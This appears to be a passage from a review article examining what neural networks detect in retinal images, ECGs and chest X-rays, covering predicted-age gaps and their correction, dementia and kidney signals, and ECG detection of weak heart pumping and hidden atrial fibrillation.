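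The education result is useful mainly as a warning about heat maps. The network's R² for education was below zero, meaning it did worse than guessing the average, yet its heat maps for education still highlighted the arteries, veins and disc. The researchers suggest that hidden correlations with other risk factors explain this. A simpler explanation is that one network predicted all six numeric labels, so its education maps may show features it learned for age or blood pressure.

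Leem and colleagues also looked for early signs of Alzheimer's disease. They compared photographs of 52 people who developed the disease an average of 8.55 years later with photographs of 52 similar people who did not develop dementia. For smoking, sleeplessness and income, the heat maps differed between the two groups in all four structures the team examined. Among the numeric labels, only the heat map for blood sugar differed, and only in the arteries.

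The team compared 12 labels across four structures, making 48 comparisons, of which two or three should look significant by chance. More than a dozen did, but these results are not independent, because the maps come from only two networks and the same small group of people. The comparison also shows only where the networks found evidence, not how well they could predict dementia, and the researchers warn against treating it as a prediction. They describe the differences as related to Alzheimer's disease but not specific to it.

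Later work tries to predict who will develop Alzheimer's disease or another dementia. *REVEAL* (2026) does this by combining photographs, retinal measurements and clinical risk factors from 39,242 UK Biobank participants. *REVEAL++* (2026) continues this approach with a method for grouping people with similar characteristics. A combined model may be most useful in a clinic, but its overall score can't show whether the retinal data contributed to the prediction.

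Researchers could test whether a network detects Alzheimer's disease itself by comparing its scores for people with and without amyloid, a protein that builds up in the brain in Alzheimer's and that doctors can detect with a PET scan or in spinal fluid. The two groups would be matched for age, sex, blood pressure and blood sugar. If the people with amyloid still scored higher, those risk factors could not easily explain the result. Researchers could also test the network on people with vascular dementia, which results from poor blood flow in the brain. If it gave them equally high scores, it would probably be detecting vessel damage rather than anything specific to Alzheimer's disease.

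### How well researchers understand each signal

Researchers understand the anemia signal best, because it has a direct physical explanation and the masking experiments support a role for the disc. It also depends least on known facts about the patient. On the D² scale, clinical facts alone reached 27% of the combined model's separation for anemia, and 54% for kidney disease in patients from the same source as the training data. The two studies used different lists of facts, so these percentages are only roughly comparable, but adding diabetes to the kidney study's list would probably widen the gap. Even for anemia, the evidence doesn't establish whether the network measures the color of the blood or damage to the vessels.

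Kidney disease comes second because damage to blood vessels in both the retina and the kidneys is a good explanation for the signal, and photographs improved predictions in patients from outside the original study group and years before diagnosis. But vessel damage would explain the results equally well if the network were detecting diabetes or long-standing high blood pressure, and heat maps can't show which it detects.

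The evidence for dementia is much weaker than for kidney disease or anemia. Few patients with dementia have retinal photographs, the most visible changes in the retina have many other causes, and the 2026 study found strong signals only for age and sex. A network could use age and sex to predict dementia without detecting any disease in the brain.

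## What does it mean when predicted age or sex differs from the true one?

People whose age is overestimated from a retinal image or ECG tend to die somewhat earlier than others of the same age, so the gap between predicted and true age contains some information about health. The gap also reflects ordinary prediction error, the effects of known diseases, and differences in how staff took the image or ECG.

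The usual measure is the predicted-age gap, which is predicted age minus true age. A network trained on retinal images from many people learns what a typical retina looks like at each age. If a 60-year-old's retina resembles that of a typical 66-year-old, the gap is +6 years. Researchers often call the predicted age a "biological age" and interpret a positive gap as a sign of faster aging.

### Why the gap depends on true age

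A network that predicts age from an ECG overestimates the age of young people and underestimates the age of old people, because an ECG only partly reveals age. If it revealed nothing, the network would make the smallest errors by predicting roughly the average age for everybody. With partial information, the best prediction lies between that average and the true age.

Barthels, Verhofstadt and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-predicted ECG age gap as a biomarker*, measured this effect using ECGs from 234,586 patients of a Belgian hospital. They fitted this line to the predictions:

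average predicted age = 17.7 + 0.675 × true age

| True age | Average predicted age | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 38.0 | +8.0 |
| 55 | 54.8 | −0.2 |
| 80 | 71.7 | −8.3 |

The gap between predicted and true age had a correlation of −0.54 with true age, so patients whose predicted age was far above their true age were mostly younger. This led to the absurd result that they survived longer and had hypertension less often (57%) than patients whose predicted age was far below their true age (70%).

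The standard correction compares each prediction with the average prediction for people of the same age:

corrected gap = predicted age − (17.7 + 0.675 × true age)

An 80-year-old with a predicted age of 76 has a raw gap of −4 years, but the average prediction at 80 is 71.7, so the corrected gap is +4.3. Barthels and colleagues also subtracted the small average gap that remained at each year of age. After this correction, hypertension affected 70% of patients with large positive gaps and 55% of those with large negative ones, and the survival trend reversed too.

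Another method, by Cole and colleagues, also divides by the slope of the line, which turns the same patient's gap into 4.3 / 0.675 = +6.4 years. This enlarges every gap by the same factor, so everyone keeps the same rank. Beheshti, Nugent and colleagues (2019), in *Bias-adjustment in neuroimaging-based brain age frameworks*, found that this method increased the variance in their brain scan data, as expected when dividing by a number below 1. Researchers can also leave the gap uncorrected and include true age as a covariate. In the Belgian data, this gave almost the same relation with mortality as correcting the gap.

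The correction can make a bad network look accurate. Some researchers add the corrected gap to the true age and report the sum as a "corrected predicted age". Suppose a useless network guesses 55 for everybody. The fitted line is then flat at 55, every corrected gap is 0, and every corrected predicted age equals the true age. Real networks vary more in their guesses, but according to *Toward MR protocol-agnostic, unbiased brain age predicted from clinical-grade MRIs*, Butler and colleagues showed that the correlation between corrected and true age stays above about 0.87 even if the scans contain no information about age. Accuracy figures are therefore informative only if researchers calculate them before the correction.

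Correction also sets the average gap to about zero at every age, so if most people began to age faster at 60, the corrected gap would not show it.

### Age gaps and mortality

Zhu and colleagues calculated a retinal age gap for UK Biobank participants. Wu and Liu report that each extra year of the gap was associated with a 2% higher rate of death (hazard ratio 1.02, p = 0.020). *Central retinal volume derived from optical coherence tomography as a potential predictor* reports that the gap predicted deaths from other causes but not cardiovascular deaths, which is odd for a measurement from a picture of blood vessels.

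Networks estimate age less precisely from ECGs. In *Age and Sex Estimation Using Artificial Intelligence From Standard 12-Lead ECGs* (2019), Attia, Friedman and colleagues trained a network on 499,727 patients and tested it on another 275,056. Its average error was 6.9 years. HCPLive reported that patients whose predicted age was more than seven years too high more often had hypertension, coronary disease or a low ejection fraction.

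*The 12-lead electrocardiogram as a biomarker of biological age* (Ladejobi and colleagues, 2021) studied this in 25,144 people aged 30 or over. The trade magazine DAIC (2021) reported that people whose predicted age exceeded their true age had higher mortality, and that the link with cardiovascular deaths became stronger after adjustment for standard risk factors. Adjustment usually weakens such links. The exception could arise because predictions are pulled toward the average age, so older people tend to have negative gaps, which hides part of the link until the analysis accounts for age.

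Lima, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) ran the largest of these ECG studies, *Deep neural network-estimated electrocardiographic age as a mortality predictor*. They used ECGs from 1,558,415 patients of a Brazilian telehealth service, kept some patients back for testing, and added two outside groups. The table shows hazard ratios for death, adjusted for age and sex, compared with people whose predicted age was within eight years of their true age.

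| Patients | More than 8 years too old | More than 8 years too young |
|---|---|---|
| Telehealth patients | 1.79 | 0.78 |
| Telehealth patients with normal ECGs | 1.53 | 0.66 |
| Public servants | 1.75 | 0.74 |
| Public servants with normal ECGs | 1.63 | 0.91 (not significant) |
| Patients with Chagas disease | 2.42 | 0.89 (not significant) |

Adjusting for hypertension, diabetes and smoking left the telehealth patients' ratio at 1.79 but lowered the public servants' ratio from 1.75 to 1.56. The lower figure is more trustworthy because researchers measured the public servants' blood pressure and blood sugar, while the telehealth patients reported these conditions themselves.

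Lima and colleagues used the raw gap between predicted and true age. The telehealth patients whose predicted age was more than eight years above their true age were 42 on average, compared with 51 for the whole test group. They suggest that older people with such ECGs had already died, but the pull toward the average would produce the same pattern without any deaths. This pull also makes a fixed eight-year limit uneven across ages. On the Belgian line, a typical 30-year-old reaches the limit, while an 80-year-old's prediction has to be 16 years above the average prediction for that age.

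Doctors could not reliably see the signal in the normal ECGs. Lima and colleagues showed three doctors pairs of ECGs from people of the same age. In each pair, the predicted age was more than eight years too high for one ECG and more than eight years too low for the other. By majority vote, the doctors identified the ECG with the higher predicted age in about 57% of 134 pairs, which was not significantly better than guessing. Their score fell from 64% before they received feedback to 46% afterwards. Heat maps in this study and the Belgian one highlighted the P wave, the small bump produced by the heart's upper chambers.

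The term "biological age" makes these gaps sound more important than they are. Among Belgian patients over 50, each year of true age raised the death rate by 10.2%, while each year of corrected gap between ECG-predicted and true age raised it by 2.0%, or 1.4% after adjustment for other risk factors. A corrected gap of ten years therefore meant about the same extra risk as being two years older.

In *Deep Learning to Estimate Biological Age From Chest Radiographs* (Raghu, Weiss and colleagues, 2021), five more years of "CXR-Age", the model's estimate from a chest X-ray, was associated with 2.45 times the rate of cardiovascular death in one test group, compared with 1.82 times for five more years of true age. However, the team first trained a network to predict age, then used it to train CXR-Age on mortality, as Mass General's *Artificial Intelligence Estimates Biological Age, Predicts Mortality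 From a Chest X-ray* describes. CXR-Age is therefore a mortality score expressed in years, and its success doesn't show that errors in age prediction contain information about health. *Deep learning-based age estimation from chest X-rays indicates cardiovascular prognosis* is more relevant because its network learned only age. Among 1,562 patients with heart failure, a high X-ray age was associated with more deaths and readmissions.

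### The retinal aging study of August 2026

The most detailed study of the retinal age gap is *Deep learning aging marker from retinal images unveils sex-specific clinical and genetic signatures*, by Trofimova, Böttger and colleagues (2026). They took RETFound, a network that had learned general features from unlabeled retinal images, and trained it to predict age using 130,360 photographs of 71,343 UK Biobank participants. They trained five copies on different parts of the data, so every participant got a prediction from a copy that had not trained on their photographs. The average error was 2.85 years. They then corrected the gap with Cole's method.

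For 4,757 people in a Rotterdam study, the error was 3.35 years, and predictions averaged 1.94 years too low. Trofimova and colleagues suggest that the Dutch retinas may have been healthier or the cameras differed. An age gap is therefore hard to interpret for a single patient at a new clinic, where a different camera could shift the result by years.

The team also trained separate models for men and women, which were no more accurate than the combined one. The combined model made women's retinas look 0.28 years older than men's, or 0.16 years after adjustment for height, which is related to eye size. Women past menopause had gaps 0.60 years higher than women before it, with men in between. Age probably doesn't explain all of the difference between the two groups of women, because menopause was still associated with a higher gap after adjustment for age. It may explain some of it, because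 women past menopause are older and the correction removed the trend with age for both sexes together, not for women alone.

Saliency maps highlighted the macula and the half of the optic disc nearer the temple, but mainly the macula in the youngest quarter of participants. Attention maps, which show how a network combines information from different parts of an image, instead highlighted the area around the macula and, in older women, the main vessels. The network's internal values were correlated with the density and branching of the vessels. The gap between predicted and true age was only weakly related to any of the 24 features the team measured, so researchers don't yet know what makes a retina look older than the person is.

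People with higher gaps smoked more, had higher blood sugar and more inflammation, and reacted more slowly. These associations were weak, at most 0.09 standard deviations for each standard deviation of gap (about four years). Over roughly 15 years, each standard deviation of gap was associated with hazard ratios of 1.03 to 1.20 for death and for diseases including stroke, dementia, cancer and chronic lung disease, after adjustment for the usual risk factors. Adding the gap significantly improved the ranking of patients by risk only for death, stroke and lung disease. It added little for cardiovascular disease overall, which fits Zhu's result. The models adjusted for whether people smoked but not for how much, so heavy smoking could explain part of the link with lung disease and death.

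Some associations appeared in only one sex, such as those with cancer and dementia in men and with thrombosis in women. When the sexes were compared directly, the difference was significant only for cancer, so the other differences may be due to chance.

Trofimova and colleagues also tested genetic variants across the genome and found 40 regions associated with the gap. Common variants accounted for about 28% of its variation. Of the 29 leading variants they could check in Rotterdam, seven replicated, including the top two. Some nearby genes play a role in cataract, macular degeneration or metabolism, and two genes associated with the gap only in women are linked to twisted retinal vessels.

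The second strongest signal was in *OCA2*, an eye pigment gene that the earlier eyeAge study also found. A person's pigment variants don't change with age, so part of the gap between predicted and true age probably comes from lifelong differences in color. Pigment is heritable too, so the gap's high heritability is weak evidence that it measures aging.

### When the predicted sex is wrong

Attia's network also predicted sex with 90.4% accuracy (HealthDay, 2019), so it was wrong for about 26,000 test patients. Siegersma and colleagues (2021) studied how ECG features of sex relate to mortality, and Sau and colleagues (2025) studied women whose ECGs a model scored as more male. This research treats predicted sex as a scale. For example, *Prediction of Atrial Fibrillation Risk Through the Integration of Genetic Information* defines a mismatch score as the probability, from 0 to 1, that the sex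 predicted from the ECG differs from the recorded sex.

In the conference abstract *Electrocardiographic Aging and Sex Misclassfication Derived From Artificial Intelligence*, Kim, Kwon and colleagues link both a high ECG age and a misclassified sex to atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Their sex model had an AUC of 0.92 on British data and 0.89 on Brazilian data.

Hormones may partly explain why predicted sex differs from true sex. In *Artificial Intelligence Enhanced Electrocardiogram Analysis for Age and Sex Classification in Youth*, the AUC for sex was between 0.65 and 0.82 in children up to 12 and about 0.95 from 13 to 21. O’Sullivan, Anjewierden and colleagues (2024), in *Pediatric sex estimation using AI-enabled ECG analysis*, note that predictions in adults correlate with sex hormone levels. But boys' and girls' bodies and hearts also grow differently during puberty, which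 could contribute to the higher AUC in the older group. If years of high blood pressure thicken a woman's heart muscle, her ECG might look more male for that reason alone. Adjusting for heart size measured by ultrasound would test this.

### Is the gap more than an error?

A perfect age predictor would have no gap between predicted and true age, so its gap could not predict death. Greater accuracy therefore doesn't make a better health measure. Yet *Accelerated retinal ageing and multimorbidity in middle-aged and older adults* and *Deep neural network-estimated age using optical coherence tomography predicts mortality* both present a smaller average error as an advantage over other aging measures. The gap from Lima's network still predicted deaths among the public servants, even though the network was off by 8.4 years on average and guessing the group's average age for everyone would have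 been off by only about 7.

The gap's link to mortality is also the best evidence that it isn't just model error. The ECG network wasn't trained on data about who died, and purely random errors can't predict death after adjustment for age. They would only make a real association look weaker. If half the variation in the gap were random, the measured effect per year of gap would be about half its true size.

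The reply doesn't work for errors that are related to health. A cataract can make a photograph hazier, and the gap was higher in people with cataracts. Networks also train on people with diseases that become more common with age, so they may learn to associate diabetic damage with an old retina. A 50-year-old with such damage would then get a high predicted age only because of diabetes. Trofimova and colleagues acknowledge that the gap probably mixes normal aging with disease.

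Following the same people over time rules out fixed traits such as pigment as the cause of a change in the gap. In *Association between the retinal age gap and systemic diseases*, a study of a Japanese cohort, the gap grew more between visits in people who developed hypertension or high blood fats. A developing cataract or a change in photograph quality could still explain part of that difference. Repeating the photographs within a few days would show how much the gap varies when a person's health has not changed.

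## How does an ECG reveal hidden atrial fibrillation or a weak heart pump?

An ECG reveals a weak heart pump mostly through changes that doctors can already measure, such as a wider main spike and a faster heart rate. Atrial fibrillation is an irregular rhythm that comes and goes, and researchers are less sure how an ECG reveals it when the heart is beating normally. The usual explanation is that the heart's upper chambers have already enlarged or scarred. However, a risk score that doesn't use the ECG predicts future atrial fibrillation about as well as a neural network that does.

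### The parts of a heartbeat

The heart has two upper chambers, the atria, and two lower ones, the ventricles. In a normal beat, an electrical signal spreads through the atria, producing a small bump on the ECG called the P wave, and makes them contract. The signal then slows briefly before it reaches the ventricles. The PR interval, from the start of the P wave to the start of the main spike, includes both the time the signal takes to cross the atria and this delay. The spike, called the QRS complex, appears as the signal spreads through the ventricles. A broader bump, the T wave, follows as the ventricles recharge for the next beat.

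Doctors also measure the QT interval, which runs from the start of the QRS complex to the end of the T wave. It shortens as the heart speeds up, so they use a version corrected for heart rate, called QTc.

A standard ECG lasts ten seconds and shows the heart's activity from 12 angles, called leads. *Deep representation learning of electrocardiogram reveals biological insights in cardiac phenotypes* says that clinicians read an ECG by comparing patterns in its waves and intervals, which may not capture everything in the trace. A neural network uses the raw voltages instead. One network for atrial fibrillation takes 500 values per second from each of eight leads, or 40,000 numbers per ECG. It doesn't need the other four leads because the ECG machine calculates them from two of the eight.

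### Detecting a weak pump

The left ventricle, the heart's main chamber, usually expels more than 50% of its blood with each beat. This share is called the ejection fraction, and doctors normally measure it with ultrasound. About 3% to 6% of people have a weak left ventricle without symptoms, according to *Screening for cardiac contractile dysfunction using an artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiogram* (Attia, Kapa and colleagues, 2019). Treatment helps, but family doctors have no cheap way to find these people.

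The Mayo Clinic team paired ECGs with ultrasound results from 44,959 patients and trained a network to recognize an ejection fraction of 35% or less. When tested on another 52,870 patients, the network had an AUC of 0.93. It detected 86.3% of the patients with a weak pump and correctly ruled it out in 85.7% of the others.

Among patients whose ejection fraction was normal at first, those with a positive result (false positives) later developed a weak pump at about four times the rate of those with a negative one (hazard ratio 4.1, 95% confidence interval 3.3 to 5.0). Paul Friedman, one of the researchers, told DAIC that the network was "presumably" detecting subtle changes that occur before the heart muscle weakens.

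High blood pressure or an old heart attack can alter an ECG and also weaken the heart years later, so the network may have detected a cause of future weakness rather than its beginning. Comparing the network with a formula based on age, blood pressure and medical history would help distinguish these possibilities. The review *Deep learning for electrocardiogram interpretation* reports that a European study had only moderate success in predicting future weakness among patients with an ejection fraction of at least 50%.

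### The EAGLE trial

The Mayo Clinic also ran a randomized trial called EAGLE to test whether such a network helps doctors in ordinary practice. Yao and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction*, randomly assigned 120 primary care teams either to see the network's results or to work as usual. The trial covered 22,641 adults without known heart failure who had an ECG during routine care. According to *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, when a patient's result was positive, doctors received an email suggesting that they consider an ultrasound scan.

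| Outcome within 90 days | Usual care | With the network's results |
|---|---|---|
| New diagnosis of ejection fraction of 50% or less | 1.6% | 2.1% |
| Same diagnosis among patients with a positive result | 14.5% | 19.5% |
| Ultrasound scan, all patients | 18.2% | 19.2% |
| Ultrasound scan, patients with a positive result | 38.1% | 49.6% |

The difference in the first row is five extra diagnoses per 1,000 people. The trial counted any ejection fraction up to 50% as low, so it included much milder weakness than the 2019 study, which set the limit at 35%. For an ejection fraction of 40% or less, *Cost-Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Electrocardiograms for Early Detection of Low Ejection Fraction* gives rates of 0.6% and 0.9%.

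The same analysis suggests that the additional scans were worthwhile. Among patients with a positive result who had a scan, 22.7% in the usual-care group and 22.1% in the alert group had an ejection fraction of 40% or less, so the scans that the alerts prompted found disease about as often as those doctors would have ordered anyway. But even with the alerts, half of the patients with a positive result had no scan within 90 days.

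A second randomized trial, *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms* (Tsai, Lin and colleagues, 2025), tested the idea in inpatients in Taiwan. According to *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* (Bollmann, Pradler and colleagues, 2026), neither trial's design could show whether patients end up healthier.

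### How much ordinary measurements recover

Neither trial explains what the network detects. *Simple models vs. deep learning in detecting low ejection fraction* (Hughes, Somani and colleagues, 2024) compares a network with much simpler models to investigate this. The researchers used Stanford patients' ECGs taken within two weeks of an ultrasound scan, and tested the models on 11,518 patients, 9.7% of whom had an ejection fraction below 35%.

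Commercial ECG software had already extracted 555 measurements from each trace, such as the height of the P wave in one lead or the area under the QRS complex in another. The team trained models on all 555 and on a shortlist of five that doctors can easily check by hand. The last column of the table shows each AUC converted to the D² scale used earlier.

| Information used | AUC | Share of the network's separation |
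|---|---|---|
| Height of the T wave in lead aVR | 0.77 | 23% |
| Five measurements, weighted sum | 0.86 | 48% |
| Five measurements, decision trees | 0.88 | 57% |
| All 555 measurements, weighted sum | 0.90 | 68% |
| All 555 measurements, decision trees | 0.92 | 82% |
| Network using the trace itself | 0.94 | 100% |

Five familiar measurements account for about half of the separation, far more than the verified sex differences in the retina did. The network's advantage over the best model with 555 measurements was not statistically significant (p = 0.08), so the remaining 18% may be partly due to chance.

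The weighted sum of five measurements is simple enough to calculate by hand:

log-odds of a weak pump = −9.10 + 0.00369 × T + 0.0203 × QRS + 0.0197 × rate + 0.000476 × depth + 0.00673 × QTc

T is the height of the T wave in lead aVR, in microvolts. QRS is the duration of the QRS complex in lead V3, in milliseconds, and depth is how far that complex dips below the baseline, in microvolts. The next table applies the formula to two invented patients.

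| Measurement | Patient A | Patient B | Increase in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| T wave in aVR | −200 | +50 | 0.92 |
| QRS duration in V3 | 90 | 130 | 0.81 |
| Heart rate | 65 | 90 | 0.49 |
| QRS depth in V3 | 800 | 1,800 | 0.48 |
| QTc | 410 | 470 | 0.40 |
| Estimated risk | 2.7% | 38% | 3.11 in total |

Each measurement accounts for less than a third of the increase in log-odds. A cardiologist would notice some of patient B's abnormalities, such as the wide QRS complex, but wouldn't normally combine all five into one number.

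Each of the five is also plausibly connected to heart failure. A heart that pumps less blood per beat often beats faster to compensate. The electrical signal takes longer to cross a damaged ventricle, which widens the QRS complex, and the muscle recharges more slowly, which lengthens QTc. Earlier studies had linked a deep dip in V3 to sudden death and the T wave in aVR to mortality.

The T wave in aVR is the best single predictor, but Hughes and colleagues cite evidence that doctors often ignore that lead. The machine calculates aVR by averaging leads I and II and inverting the result. An upright T wave in aVR therefore means that the T waves in leads I and II are, on average, inverted, so the same information is visible in leads that doctors do look at.

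Some of the Stanford network's success may come from even more obvious signs. About 6.5% of the test patients had a pacemaker, and 4.6% had left bundle branch block, a conduction fault that doctors recognize easily. Retesting the models without these patients would show how well they detect a weak pump when the ECG looks unremarkable.

### Testing the simple models elsewhere

Hughes and colleagues also tested the models on patients at Columbia University's medical center in New York and on UK Biobank volunteers. They could not test the models with 555 measurements there, because those measurements were not available.

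| Model | Stanford | Columbia | UK Biobank |
|---|---|---|---|
| T wave in aVR | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Five measurements, weighted sum | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.83 |
| Five measurements, decision trees | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| Network | 0.94 | 0.88 | 0.72 |

They conclude that simpler models work better across hospitals. The Columbia results don't support this, because the simple models lost as much accuracy as the network did, and the network remained the most accurate. The claim therefore depends on UK Biobank, where the network did worse than a single T wave. (The paper's text gives its AUC there as 0.74, not 0.72.) Only 96 of the 34,280 volunteers had a weak pump, so all the UK Biobank figures are imprecise.

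The researchers suspect that the British machines processed the signal differently, although they tried eight ways of preparing the traces and reported the best result. Such differences are a risk for any network that reads raw voltages. Bollmann and colleagues also mention signal format as an issue for a commercial network that otherwise did well in four American health systems.

Other teams have built models from standard measurements. *An explainable artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram analysis model* used 178 of them. In *Web‐Based Application of Simplified Machine Learning for Detecting Reduced LVEF*, Kawakami, Doi and colleagues (2026) used data from 21,471 patients to turn such a model into a web application.

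### Compressing a trace into a few factors

Standard ECG measurements capture only features that someone has already defined. FactorECG, developed by van de Leur and colleagues, instead uses a neural network to find a small set of factors that summarize the whole trace, then shows how each factor changes the trace.

Methods of this type use a variational autoencoder, which consists of two networks. An encoder reduces each trace to a short list of numbers, and a decoder tries to redraw the trace from that list. Training minimizes a cost:

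cost = error in the redrawn trace + β × distance of the factors from a standard bell curve

The first term makes the factors informative. The second, weighted by β, keeps their values in a common range and discourages needless overlap between them. The network learns the factors without any data on ejection fraction. Researchers later fit a simple formula that predicts ejection fraction from the factors.

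As with the StylEx controls, the researchers vary each factor separately and look at the traces the decoder produces. If a factor widens the QRS complex and has a large weight in the formula, wide complexes evidently raise the prediction. StylEx explains an existing classifier, but here the factors are the formula's only inputs, so the formula can't depend on anything else.

*Unsupervised feature extraction using deep learning empowers discovery of genetic determinants* explains that training a model to compress ECGs favors the factors that capture most of the variation between traces. A tiny notch that barely alters the trace could therefore be lost, even if it matters for the ejection fraction. Two factors can also look alike to a doctor, and one factor can change several waves at once.

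In *A Novel Variational Autoencoder Framework for Explainable AI‐ECG*, Patlatzoglou, Pastika and colleagues trained an autoencoder of this kind on more than three million ECGs. They argue that explanations added to an already trained network have mostly been ambiguous and inconsistent. Geneticists also use such factors as traits.

Known ECG signs now largely explain the signal for a weak heart pump, and most of them have a plausible physiological cause. The hidden part was mainly how informative these signs are in combination.

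### Atrial fibrillation during a normal rhythm

During atrial fibrillation, the atria quiver instead of contracting. The P wave disappears and the beats become irregular, so doctors can easily recognize an episode on an ECG. But episodes may be short and cause no symptoms, even though they still increase the risk of stroke. An ECG taken between episodes usually looks normal.

Attia, Noseworthy and colleagues trained a network to identify people with atrial fibrillation from normal-looking ECGs (*An artificial intelligence-enabled ECG algorithm for the identification of patients*, 2019). They used 649,931 ECGs in normal rhythm from 180,922 Mayo Clinic patients. They counted a patient as positive if any ECG on file showed atrial fibrillation or atrial flutter, a related rhythm.

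On 36,280 new patients, 8.4% of whom were positive, the AUC was 0.87 using a single ECG and 0.90 using the highest score from all of a patient's ECGs within a month. Taking the highest score could give higher scores to patients who had many recordings because they were ill, but averaging the scores gave a similar AUC of 0.89.

With one ECG, the network detected 79.0% of patients with atrial fibrillation and correctly gave a negative result to 79.5% of those without it. Because most patients did not have atrial fibrillation, only 26% of those with a positive result had it, according to the review *Artificial intelligence for the detection, prediction, and management of atrial fibrillation*.

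Peter Noseworthy told Physics World that the network identifies many subtle patterns rather than one shared by all the traces. Cardiologists might recognize these patterns as mild abnormalities and ignore them. The ejection fraction models similarly combine small differences, but nobody has reproduced most of this network's performance with a short list of measurements. Hughes and colleagues mention an earlier atrial fibrillation model that used simple measurements and did far worse than networks. However, that model and the networks were trained on different patients, so the comparison is less reliable than the one at Stanford.

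### What the labels contain

Attia and colleagues wanted to detect lasting changes in the atria, so they accepted ECGs from any time after a patient's first recorded episode of atrial fibrillation. They also accepted ECGs from up to 31 days before it, assuming the changes would already be present. Of the ECGs they used to test positive patients, 55.7% were recorded within a week of the ECG that showed the episode.

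A patient who has just had an episode may be taking drugs to control the heart's rhythm, and the same research group had already shown that networks can detect the level of such drugs from an ECG. So in some patients, the network may have detected the drugs. The episode itself could also temporarily change the ECG.

The controls also differed in when their ECGs were taken. The team tested them on their first ECG on file, but tested positive patients on one from around or after their first recorded episode, when they may have been older and sicker than at their own first ECG. The team also excluded 11,880 patients whose records listed a diagnosis of atrial fibrillation but had no ECG confirming it. This made the labels cleaner, but a clinic can't exclude such ambiguous patients.

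Undetected disease in the controls has the opposite effect on the score. Attia and colleagues acknowledged that some controls probably had the wrong label, as AJMC's *AI Can Help ECG Detect Atrial Fibrillation, Mayo Clinic Study Says* reports. Suppose a share m of the controls have atrial fibrillation that nobody has recorded, and that the network scores them like known patients. Then:

measured AUC = (1 − m) × true AUC + m × 0.5

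If m were 5%, a measured AUC of 0.87 would correspond to a true AUC of 0.89. Hidden disease in the controls therefore makes the network look worse than it is, but signs of treatment exaggerate how well it would find undiagnosed patients.

Suzuki, Motogi and colleagues (2022), in *Identifying patients with atrial fibrillation during sinus rhythm on ECG*, tested how the timing of the ECG affects detection at a heart hospital in Tokyo. A network trained on normal-rhythm ECGs from the month before the first recorded episode had an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.88 for one trained on ECGs from the month after and 0.86 for one trained on both. The difference could be due to chance, because the test sets contained only about 33 to 55 patients with atrial fibrillation. The network trained on the later ECGs also had more patients to learn from, 242 compared with 167. But the order was the same in a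 larger group of patients with structural heart disease, where the AUCs were 0.75 (before), 0.81 (after) and 0.78 (both).

They then examined ECGs recorded at other times. The table shows how often two of the networks gave a positive result.

| Patients and time of the ECG | Trained on ECGs before the first episode | Trained on ECGs before and after it |
|---|---|---|
| Atrial fibrillation, over a year before | 39% | 47% |
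| Atrial fibrillation, 6 to 12 months before | 39% | 60% |
| Atrial fibrillation, 3 to 6 months before | 46% | 65% |
| Atrial fibrillation, 1 to 3 months before | 55% | 65% |
| Atrial fibrillation, 1 to 3 months after | 58% | 83% |
| Atrial fibrillation, over a year after | 53% | 78% |
| Controls followed for less than three years | 26–32% | 37–47% |
| Controls followed for at least three years | 14% | 21% |

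Detection improves as the first recorded episode approaches. The network trained on both kinds of ECG flagged 47% of future patients more than a year before that episode, but it also flagged up to 47% of the controls with shorter follow-up. How well it predicts distant episodes therefore depends heavily on the choice of controls.

Undetected atrial fibrillation might explain why the networks flagged so many of the controls with shorter follow-up. If so, positive results should become steadily rarer as follow-up gets longer, but there was no such trend among people followed for less than three years. The explanation may instead be that patients who stay with a heart hospital for three years differ from those who leave. The networks had also trained only on controls from the long-followed group.

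### Monitoring people without a diagnosis

A stricter test is to apply the network to people without known atrial fibrillation and then monitor their hearts. Noseworthy and colleagues (2022) did this in *Artificial intelligence-guided screening for atrial fibrillation using electrocardiogram during sinus rhythm*, with 1,003 patients who had risk factors for stroke and an average age of 74. The network divided the patients into high- and low-risk groups based on an ECG from their routine care, and they wore a heart monitor for an average of 22 days.

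The monitors detected atrial fibrillation in 48 of the 633 high-risk patients (7.6%) and 6 of the 370 low-risk patients (1.6%). None of the patients had already been diagnosed with atrial fibrillation, so treatment for it can't explain this difference. But some may have had recent episodes that nobody noticed, and temporary effects of those episodes could have contributed to the difference.

The team also compared the participants with similar people who received usual care. Over about ten months, doctors found atrial fibrillation in 10.6% of the high-risk participants, compared with 3.6% under usual care. In the low-risk group, the figures were 2.4% and 0.9%, a difference that was not statistically significant. Both rates were nearly three times as high with monitoring, so the increase over usual care mainly reflects the use of monitors. The network identified the people most likely to benefit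 from wearing one. The team did not assign patients randomly, so the volunteers may also have differed from their matches.

### Has the atrium already changed?

The usual explanation for the signal is atrial cardiomyopathy, a disease of the atrial muscle that makes fibrillation more likely. Electrical impulses have farther to travel in an enlarged atrium, and scar tissue slows or diverts them. Between episodes of fibrillation, either change could lengthen the P wave or alter its shape.

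Suzuki and colleagues cite a long-term study in which growth of the left atrium, or a decline in its function, predicted later atrial fibrillation, so the atria had begun to change before the diagnosis. Networks can also find evidence of hidden atrial fibrillation without an ECG. Yuan, Stein and colleagues trained a model on ultrasound videos of hearts in normal rhythm to identify patients who had an episode of atrial fibrillation within 90 days (*Deep learning evaluation of echocardiograms to identify occult atrial fibrillation*, 2024). Ultrasound shows the size and movement of the atria directly, although a network can also estimate a patient's age and sex from it.

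The direction of cause is harder to establish, because fibrillation also enlarges the atria. Suzuki and colleagues cite two studies of patients whose normal rhythm had been restored with an electric shock. In one, the left atrium had barely shrunk a week after the shock, from 44.8 mm to 44.3 mm across. In the other, its volume relative to body size was about 9% smaller after a month. An ECG from the week after an episode may therefore reflect stretching caused by that episode, which could explain why networks did better with traces recorded afterwards.

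Khurshid, Friedman and colleagues (2021) avoided much of this problem by predicting new atrial fibrillation up to five years ahead. They trained their network on 45,770 primary care patients at Massachusetts General Hospital. Saliency maps showed that the P wave influenced the predictions most, which fits the atrial explanation. But maps from the networks that predict age from an ECG also highlighted the P wave, and age is a major risk factor for atrial fibrillation, so an ECG network could be using the P wave partly to estimate age.

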